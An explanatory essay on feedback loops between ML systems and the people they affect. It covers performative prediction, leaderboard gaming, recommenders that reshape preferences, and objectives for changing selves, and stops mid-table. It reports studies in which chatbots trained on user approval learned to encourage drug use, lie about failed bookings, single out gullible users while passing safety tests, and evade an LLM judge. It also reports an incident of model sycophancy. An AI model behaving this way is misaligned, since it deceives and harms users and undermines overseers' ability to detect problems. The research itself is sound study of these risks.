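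In the counterexample with alternating outcomes, suppose the engineer forecasts 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. The outcomes are then 1 and 0 equally often, and the average loss is 0.2601. The best fixed forecast for those outcomes is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, so the mixture is stable to within about 0.01. This difference shrinks towards zero as the two forecasts move closer to 0.5.

Retraining on only the latest outcome gives an even mixture of 0 and 1, which isn't stable. Its average loss is 1, against 0.25 for a fixed forecast of a half. If the engineer instead retrains on every outcome so far, the oscillation dies out. Starting from 0, her forecasts go 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43, and get closer to a half.

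This method may require very many launches, and a large platform might manage only a few dozen a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), the same two researchers give a procedure for convex losses that needs roughly d log(1/δ) launches, up to a constant factor, where d is the number of settings and δ is the permitted error. The number needed by the earlier method grew as a power of 1/δ. They also prove that when εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the settings of all the models in the mixture their procedure finds gives a single stable model.

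The new theorems remove the conditions on how people respond, but stability still means only that no other fixed model would do better on the data. A lender could run a stable mixture of models that makes its risky customers poorer. The lender would also choose at random which model assesses each applicant, so two people with identical records could get different answers.

### Applicants who adapt to the rule

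Strategic classification concerns people who, unlike the coin and the drivers, care what a model predicts about them. An institution publishes or reveals a rule, and people change their records to get a better result from it. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention families who buy books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success.

Perdomo and colleagues simulate a version in which a bank predicts default from features such as the number of open credit lines. Applicants want a low predicted risk, but changing a feature takes effort that grows with the square of the change. Suppose each credit line adds 2 to the risk score, and closing k of them takes effort worth k². An applicant gains 2k − k², which is highest at k = 1, so everyone closes one line, which doesn't affect whether they repay.

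If everyone responds equally, so that all the scores fall by 2, little harm follows because the applicants stay in the same order and the bank can adjust its cutoff. Problems arise when some people can adapt more easily than others. For example, Ann has four credit lines and Ben has five, but closing a line takes Ben a third of the effort it takes Ann. If Ann closes one and Ben closes three, Ann has three left and Ben has two. Ben now looks like the safer borrower, and adjusting the cutoff can't restore the correct order.

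The bank does best by anticipating the responses when it chooses the rule. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the others react. The bank's best rule is the performatively optimal model. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that computing even a local optimum is PLS-hard, which again means no efficient general method is known.

Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records in their simulation but assumed how borrowers would react. The simulation can therefore test whether retraining converges under that assumption, but not whether borrowers react that way. Evidence about real reactions can come from people whose income or reputation depends on a machine's score.

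### Creators and recommender systems

Recommender systems depend on content made by people who watch closely what the systems promote. In 2018 Facebook changed its news feed ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported from internal documents that a like was worth 1 point in the new formula, a reshare without comment 5, and a significant comment 30.

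Suppose a post scores 1 point for each like and 30 for each long comment. A politician can publish a calm post that would get 200 likes and 2 long comments, scoring 260, or an angry one that would get 50 likes and 20 long comments, scoring 650. If comments used to come mainly from friends talking to each other, 30 points may have been a sensible weight. It becomes less sensible once politicians write posts to provoke comments, because a comment is then more likely to be part of a quarrel.

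According to the same documents, political parties in Europe told Facebook that this was happening. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80 percent negative, and blamed the change in the algorithm. The estimate is the party's own, and parties have other reasons to attack their opponents. But it is direct evidence of the mechanism, because the people who changed their behaviour explained why.

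The ranking changed the options as well as the measure. When four posts in five are negative, a reader who prefers positive ones has fewer to choose from, even if her tastes and the ranking formula stay the same. Retraining doesn't bring the missing posts back. A system that learns from the new posts may correctly find that angry ones get more comments, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that displaying something prominently also makes people more likely to click on it. In both cases, the ranking helped produce the data that support it.

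### Leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank AI developers' models, and a high rank brings customers and publicity. On Chatbot Arena, one of the best known, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Developers can raise a model's rating without making it more useful, either by testing many versions and publishing only the one that happened to score highest, or by training the model to give the kinds of answers that win votes.

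*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Selection alone would then make the highest rating about 20 points too high on average. This excess is the lucky error of regressional Goodhart, and fresh votes on the chosen version would remove it.

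Collecting new votes doesn't correct for training a model to please voters, because the model does win more votes. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its score on a standard test of knowledge didn't improve. Arena's operators disputed the paper's estimates of how much developers gain in practice.

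In April 2025 Meta announced that an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, had placed second on the leaderboard. The public version later entered at 32nd. The gap reflects tuning, selection and any other differences between the two versions, so it doesn't measure the effect of any one of them.

Competition on a leaderboard doesn't always make its rankings unreliable. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had been competing for years. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but the models that had done best on the old ones generally did best on the new ones too. One likely reason for the contrast with Chatbot Arena is that an image classifier has few ways to score well except by labelling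 pictures correctly, while a chat model can also win votes with longer or more cheerful answers.

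## When a system gains by changing the people it serves

A chat model that wins votes with cheerful answers does little to change the voters. A system that deals with the same people every day can also raise its score by changing them. For example, a news service can predict clicks more accurately by showing readers so much football that they stop clicking on anything else.

A real system gains by changing people's preferences only if those preferences can be changed, training rewards changing them, and the system learns how. Most studies test one of these conditions and assume the others.

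### Auto-induced distributional shift

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the title's term for a change in a learning system's data that the system's own behaviour causes. The term covers the same feedback loop as performative prediction, but Krueger and colleagues ask when training leads a system to exploit the loop. A news service, for example, may change its readers' interests or drive away readers with unusual ones, and either change makes clicks easier to predict. Some systems are meant to cause such shifts, as when a collision alarm changes how drivers behave.

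An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the score. It is hidden from a learner that wouldn't pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited training. A recommender that learns from one click at a time gets no credit for next month's clicks, so its incentive to change its readers is present but hidden. Engineers may depend on the incentive staying hidden without realising it, and a new training method can then reveal it even if the reward function stays the same.

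Krueger and colleagues built two small tests for this. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the best forecast for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Forecasting 0 for both then gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. If the learner instead always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number, its error on that number rises from 1 to about 1.25, but its error on the first disappears, so the total falls to about 1.25.

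In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The training algorithm counts only the present reward, so the agent should learn to defect. An agent that cooperates fails the test because it gives up reward now to change its environment in a way that raises later rewards, as a recommender would if it gave up clicks today to make a reader more predictable.

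Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed. Each learner still adjusted only to its present reward, but selection happened at the end of each interval, when learners that had been cooperating were earning more.

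Agents sometimes failed even when they were trained to look only one step ahead. In three of five runs, an agent using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward for each action, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. If each move had followed cooperation and defection equally often, the agent would have estimated 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But an agent mostly repeats its last move, so it usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. This can bring the two estimates so close together that the agent goes on cooperating. So training a system to look only one step ahead doesn't guarantee that it will act short-sightedly.

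The proposed fix, context swapping, rotates the learners through several copies of the environment, so the benefit of cooperating in one copy goes to whichever learner comes next. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level in most versions of the tests, but with ten learners and a replacement after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

Context swapping didn't work well in a simulated news service. In the simulation, showing readers an article always increases their interest in similar ones, and readers who like what they see visit more often. Readers therefore change under any recommender, and the experiment tests whether population-based training changes them more. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, readers were typically all of one type. Among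 recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, those trained this way had changed readers more than equally accurate ones that weren't.

Krueger and colleagues don't aim to keep people's preferences fixed. A good article may still change a reader's mind, and hiding the incentive means only that the system isn't rewarded for the change.

### A recommender that plans ahead

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that engineers predict how a recommender will change users' preferences before they deploy it. They tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes drift towards those they expect the feed to satisfy. Users choose more consistently when they have certain tastes, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them towards those tastes.

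The researchers scored each recommender's results by three sets of tastes: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with a random feed. The random feed is a rough inaction baseline.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
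| Plans ahead, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first two columns of scores match the two totals for the video service at the start. Planning ahead raised engagement by 31 percent, but the items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by the users' starting tastes. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far.

The third recommender also planned ahead, but its objective was the sum of all three scores. It got about 30 percent less engagement than the unpenalised planner and 7.5 percent less than the short-sighted recommender. The penalty discourages every change the designers haven't listed as safe, so it would also apply to a recommender that gave someone a lasting love of opera.

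A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer them from past choices and to predict how they would change under a new recommender. The estimates were sometimes well off. For the unpenalised planner, the three scores add up to about 6.3, but the model estimated 8.9. It still ranked the planners with and without the penalty correctly. The method requires an assumption about how tastes lead to clicks, which would be hard to get right for real people.

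The simulation shows that training can reward a system for changing its users. It doesn't show how common this is, because the researchers deliberately chose a setting where a system that planned ahead would act on the incentive.

### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up

In these simulations, the recommender only chose which items to show. A chatbot can say almost anything, so it has many more ways to influence a rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a chatbot would discover harmful ways to influence ratings by itself.

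The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its answers. The researchers then trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and used the updated model in the next round. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up data.

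| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use or theft | Support for giving in | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see this | Not hearing about an error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or discourage the user from booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The conversation after a good experience with it | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
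| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. This surprised the researchers because the model had behaved well beforehand in nearly all the settings, and the method could reinforce only what the model happened to say. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

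In reality, many people would give a therapist a bad rating for encouraging a drug habit. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of "gameable" users, those whose approval the model could win by harmful means. Even when 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while it gave everyone else proper advice. This information suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without such descriptions.

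Suppose each of 100 users gives one point for the kind of answer she prefers, and two of them prefer encouragement. Giving everyone good advice earns 98 points, encouraging everyone earns 2, and telling the users apart and giving each what she prefers earns 100. The last two points are a small part of the total, but the reward includes no penalty for pursuing them. Someone who checked 50 random conversations would have about a 36 percent chance of seeing neither of the users who prefer encouragement.

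Standard tests often missed the problem too. Even models trained entirely with gameable users often scored no worse than the original model on tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained models' scores no longer differed from the original's.

The researchers tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the total. But it improved the scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

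The other remedy, which often helped, used a second language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, which the judge was less likely to notice. For instance, it asked users whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy and political settings, the judge could recognise most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

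The researchers also had one of the trained therapy models write out its reasoning before it answered, and the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so this isn't firm evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming", because the model mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had. A user who gives a high rating to a lie about her booking still wants a ticket, just as she did before. The smoking example is closer to changing people, since the model affects what users do and therefore how they rate the rest of the conversation, but the researchers describe that setting as unrealistic. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns. Training on up to ten was unstable and didn't make the behaviour much worse, so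 the experiment provides little evidence about influence that builds up slowly.

### Feedback from real users

Williams and colleagues cite a related study from the same year, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. It found that training on human feedback led models to mislead the real people who checked their answers to factual and coding questions.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used reactions from users of Meta's chatbot to train a reward model that predicted which answers would get a heart. About one in a thousand answers got one. They then trained three versions of a chat model with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the predicted hearts no weight, a low weight or a higher weight. In a live test, the low weight increased the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent and the higher weight by 28 percent. Both versions scored lower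 on helpfulness and safety than the version trained without the heart reward.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Users often gave hearts when ending a conversation warmly, and models that optimised too hard for hearts kept adding lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" This is good evidence that training on real feedback can teach a model to exploit it. The users may not have changed, since the same people could have been reacting to different messages.

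A similar problem affected ChatGPT in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to its GPT-4o model made it flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. The update combined several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably made the problem worse.

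OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. Because of the positive results, it released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

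In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But it could also strengthen the incentive to change people, since in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender that planned ahead changed its users the most.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They counted conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users seemed to send messages the assistant had written for them, and some of these users later regretted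 it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more harmful ones. These results make the simulated users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues more plausible. They show that training on approval could reward harmful influence, but not that such training caused the influence in these conversations.

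None of these studies follows the same people while a system trains on their feedback, so they can't show whether a deployed system learned to change what its users want.

### How far people move

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on how preferences change. For example, people often value something more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak, and the wording of a question can affect which answer they prefer.

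*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether talking to an AI makes people more willing to do it again. In two experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute chat with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. The assigned partner affected this preference both among people who had initially wanted an AI and among those who had wanted a human.

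This doesn't mean that the AI won over a quarter of the participants. About 68 percent of the AI group and 62 percent of the human group had preferred an AI beforehand. Most of the difference therefore came from people who talked to a stranger and then became less keen on AI. (The comparison is approximate, because the first question was about the experience they had just recalled and the second was about a future one.)

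Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human about them. They could say yes to both.

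| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as a shift that happens only when conversations are personal. The non-personal group hardly changed, so daily use wasn't enough to cause it. But interest in AI rose almost as much among people who could discuss anything, and fewer than 10 percent of their conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43 percent in the personal group. A small amount of personal conversation may be enough to cause the shift, or something else about unrestricted conversation may contribute to it.

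Part of the change may be learning. In the short experiments, people rated the AI as more supportive after talking to it than they had expected. They resemble the restaurant customer who switched to steak when he learned that the kitchen was good. In the 28-day study, people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were also more likely to choose an AI at the end. This is only a correlation, and people who share more problems probably receive more validation. In all these studies, people said what they would choose, but the researchers didn't track whom they later turned to.

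Those participants knew what they were talking to, and nobody had told the AI to change their preferences. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested deliberate influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This continued for eight weeks. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

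When the question was yes-or-no, covert persuasion moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more detailed scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

A chatbot's total influence depends on how often it tries to influence people and how well each attempt works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the two separately in experiments on public policy, finance and health. Both were low in the study by Velez and colleagues. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of people in the covert group never saw it come up, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested economic topics to encourage such conversations. Among people who received the arguments because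 of the covert instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A covert conversation typically contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open one.

The comparison probably exaggerates the open conversation's advantage in lasting influence, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, when some of the covert arguments were already weeks old. In a related test earlier in the study, a chatbot that presented social media favourably moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later.

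Covert persuasion also had drawbacks for the provider, because people in that group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

The experiment tested a company's instructions, not tactics that a system learned from feedback. Training a system on users' approval would do little to encourage arguments against their views. When Velez and colleagues generated openly persuasive replies to the same messages, a reward model scored them 0.41 standard deviations below the covert ones. Training on approval seems more likely to produce agreement, as it did with the simulated users who asked about politics. Agreement could strengthen views that people already hold, and an experiment in which the chatbot always takes the other side can't measure that effect.

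## Which version of a changing preference should count

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some weeks later, she asks it to order a burger. The assistant can follow her earlier preference by refusing or her current one by ordering the burger. Carroll and colleagues then suppose that engineers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice now eats badly and is content. Her earlier self would be horrified but can no longer be consulted.

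### A reward function for each outlook

Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function of ordinary reinforcement learning with a separate one for each outlook the person might have. An outlook, written θ, includes anything that affects her ratings, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. When the system takes an action, the model gives the probability of each combination of next state and next outlook, so an action can change the world, the person or both. R(s, a, s′; θ) is the reward that someone with outlook θ would give for going from state s to state s′ by action a. The model includes this rating for every outlook, even those she doesn't have at that step.

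A policy is optimal for an outlook if it gets the highest expected total rating when someone with that outlook rates every step. The situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for all the outlooks the person could come to have.

The model measures influence against an inaction baseline, here how her outlook would have developed without the system. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it makes her outlook develop differently from the baseline. This definition includes side effects. Suppose engineers reward a system only for behaving as randomly as possible, and random behaviour happens to unsettle its users. The objective creates an influence incentive even though the reward doesn't depend on the users. Some earlier definitions count only cases where the system scores higher because of the change.

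In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary outlook. Ordinary Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates the same two actions at 100 and −100. The totals over three steps are as follows.

| What the system does | Ratings at the time | Ordinary Bob's ratings | Conspiracy theorist's ratings |
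|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 30 | 30 | −300 |
| Shows him conspiracy theories | 100 | −300 | 300 |

By the ratings he gives at the time, influencing him scores −100 on the first step and 100 on each later step. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores higher, with a total of 20 against 0. Over three, influencing him scores higher, with 100 against 30, and each further step widens the gap by 90.

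The same numbers apply to Diana, who is tired and on the couch scrolling through her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she rates a nudge −100, but once she has exercised, she rates nudges 100, including those she gets while tired. Many people who would protect Bob from the system would let the trainer nudge Diana, although the mathematics is the same.

### How far ahead the system plans

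Carroll and colleagues define the real-time reward as the total of the ratings given at the time. Their Theorem 1 gives a condition under which maximising this reward always leads to influence, provided the system plans far enough ahead.

The theorem applies when there are finitely many states, actions have predictable results, and the person has two possible outlooks and cannot return from the second to the first. It compares the best long-run average reward per step that the system can get without changing her, as she rates it under her first outlook, with an average it can get after changing her, as she rates it under her second. If the second average is higher, then over a long enough period every optimal policy changes her.

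The proof sets a fixed loss against a gain that keeps growing. Suppose changing her takes k steps and loses C points in total, and the system then gains g more points per step than it otherwise would. Over H steps, changing her is worth

g(H − k) − C,

which is positive once H exceeds k + C/g. If the change takes 10 steps, loses 1,000 points and gains 1 point per step, it pays off after 1,010 steps. A person who hated the prospect ten times as much would only delay this to 10,010. (Bob falls just outside the theorem, because leaving him alone restores his old outlook, but the arithmetic is similar.)

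Keeping the horizon short rules out influence that takes many steps to achieve or to yield a reward, but it can cause other harm. Suppose a reader who trusts a news service rates ordinary news 5 and clickbait 7. The day after clickbait, she is disillusioned and rates news 1 and clickbait 0, but a day of news restores her trust. A service that plans one day ahead alternates clickbait and news and earns 31 points in a week, whereas showing news every day would have earned 35.

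A service that plans the whole week scores 37 points by showing news for six days and clickbait on the last. If it makes a new two-day plan each morning, the best plan is always news today and clickbait tomorrow, so it never shows the clickbait.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to make its users addicted, which takes more time. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case where influence is optimal over any odd number of steps but never over an even number.

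Engineers can also be wrong about how far ahead their system plans. A video service might choose one video at a time, always picking the one with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session. Session length depends partly on what the service will recommend next, and each retraining uses sessions that the latest version produced. Choosing by the current predictions and then updating them is a standard way to solve long-horizon problems. If the predictions are accurate and users' behaviour follows stable rules, the service ends up with the best long-run policy, although it never explicitly plans beyond the next video.

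### Eight objectives

Since no choice of horizon removes every bad incentive, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose ratings count. The table gives the best policy under each objective for Bob, who starts with his ordinary outlook, for the news reader, and for Derek, a would-be poet adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The would-be poet's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he never gets started. An AI assistant could motivate him, but once he lives as a poet, he hates it and rates each step −10.

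| Objective | Ratings that count | Bob | Would-be poet | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those at each step | Influence | Leave alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Those at the end | Influence | Encourage until the last step | News |
| Initial | Those at the start | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Those the person would have had without the system | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait |
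| Constrained | Those at each step, with influence forbidden | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| Myopic | Current rating of the next step only | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait |
| Privileged | Those of one outlook the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unanimous improvement | Those of every outlook, each compared with inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

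The argument for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment should judge it. Bob's case is one counterexample, and the paper gives another. Suppose a notification puts a user in a generous mood, in which she rates the next step 20 points higher. In her normal mood she rates a step without a notification 5 and a step with one 0, so in the generous mood she rates them 25 and 20. Over three steps, two notifications followed by none earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while sending none earns 15. A system maximising real-time reward would therefore send the two notifications, even though she prefers none in either mood.

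This happens because real-time reward treats a point from one outlook as equal to a point from another. It would not help for ordinary Bob to replace his −100 with a rating low enough to outweigh everything after the first push, because the conspiracy theorist could raise his own ratings in response, and the two would keep adjusting their ratings forever.

Final reward is based on the idea that people judge best in hindsight, but the system can influence which preferences a person has when looking back. Even over a single step, it scores higher by converting Bob, who then rates the step 100, than by leaving him alone, in which case he rates it 10. With Derek, it encourages the poetry until the last step and then lets him give up, so that he has his old ambition again when he gives his rating. Standard training on human feedback resembles this objective because raters judge an answer after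 reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain flattery and deception in language models.

Using people's initial ratings can still give a system reason to change them, even though their later ratings don't count. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when engineers learn his preferences, the system keeps him one, and if he happens to recover, it converts him again. Learning his preferences afresh may not help, because by then he says he wants more of the same. Derek, by contrast, loses his initial preference because the assistant serves it so well, and the assistant keeps encouraging him even though he now rates every step −10.

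The natural-shift objective uses the outlooks people would have had without the system, which is meant to avoid holding them to the outlooks they started with. Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so it still makes him a poet. The news reader would have kept trusting the service if it had shown her only news, so the objective scores every item as a trusting reader would. The service therefore keeps showing her clickbait after she has stopped trusting it.

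The constrained objective maximises real-time reward but allows only policies under which the person's outlook develops as it would have under inaction. In most of the paper's examples, that leaves only inaction. Diana stays on the couch, and a tutor or therapist could hardly do the job. Myopic reward fails with clickbait and also with Derek, whose first step towards poetry looks good to him.

Designers could instead favour the outlook they believe is right, such as what the person would want if she were better informed and free of bias. But someone has to decide which outlook that is, and nobody can ask a perfectly informed version of Bob what he would want. Favouring an outlook also doesn't keep it from changing. If designers favour Derek's ambition, the result is a poet who no longer has that ambition.

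The last objective, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if its expected total is at least as high as inaction's under every outlook the person could reach. Among these policies, the system picks one that it can't improve for any outlook without making it worse for another. Neither step requires comparing points across outlooks. The objective works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both, like Taylor now, would rather Taylor chose either one than stayed undecided, so the system may encourage either.

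Diana gets no nudges under this rule, because her tired self objects. Kanwal and Tran complain that inaction always passes the test and would probably often be the recommendation. The veto also extends to outlooks that only the system could produce. Suppose Bob would ordinarily welcome fact-checks but would loathe them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The rule then forbids the fact-checks, even if he never becomes one.

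### Choosing for changing selves

Philosophers were arguing about such cases long before recommender systems. Parfit's book also describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to, and in middle age he does ask. She may feel that she made the promise to the young man and that the older one can't release her from it.

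Alice put her assistant in much the same position. Both she and the nobleman foresaw a change and said which preference should take priority, so the case for their earlier preferences is stronger than the case for Derek's. The dynamic-reward model has trouble recording this because, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, it can express ratings of what happens but can't directly express preferences about changes of outlook.

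Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, whose values she combines in a weighted average. For Bob over three steps, leaving him alone is the better choice if his ordinary outlook has more than about 65 percent of the weight. The answer depends on the weights. Weighting each self by how long it lasts, which might seem fair, would let a system give the conspiracy theorist most of the weight by converting Bob early. Weighting selves by their closeness to the present one avoids this, but brings the result closer to that of initial reward, which risks freezing people as they are.

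L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a child, change what people care about and cannot be appreciated in advance. A childless person who rates parenthood is therefore guessing. This is a reason to give initial ratings less weight in general, though perhaps not Bob's, since a person can know that a conspiracy theory is false without ever having believed it. Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover who they will become. This may justify a person's own choice, but it is a poor reason for a system to make that choice for her.

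### Learning what someone wants while acting

All the objectives so far assume that the system knows how the person would rate each step. In practice it has to learn this, often while it is already acting, and its actions can affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Success is easier in banking, so the child will score 10 by the banker reward if the parent says "banker", and 1 by the doctor reward if the parent says "doctor".

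A learning process, in this model, is a rule that gives the probability of each candidate reward function R after any complete history h of actions and observations. It is uninfluenceable if the probabilities come entirely from learning about the environment μ, so that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where the sum covers all possible environments. The agent's actions may reveal which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function goes with that environment. A process is unriggable if the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, is the same in expectation whatever policy the agent follows. Otherwise the process is riggable.

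Suppose the child knows that the parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one. Asking either parent reveals the same fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, the process is unriggable, since the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the answer depends on which one the child asks. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable.

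Now suppose that asking the mother also loses the child 1 point by either reward.

| The child asks | Answer | Score by the reward learned | Score by the banker reward | Score by the doctor reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Banker | 9 | 9 | 0 |
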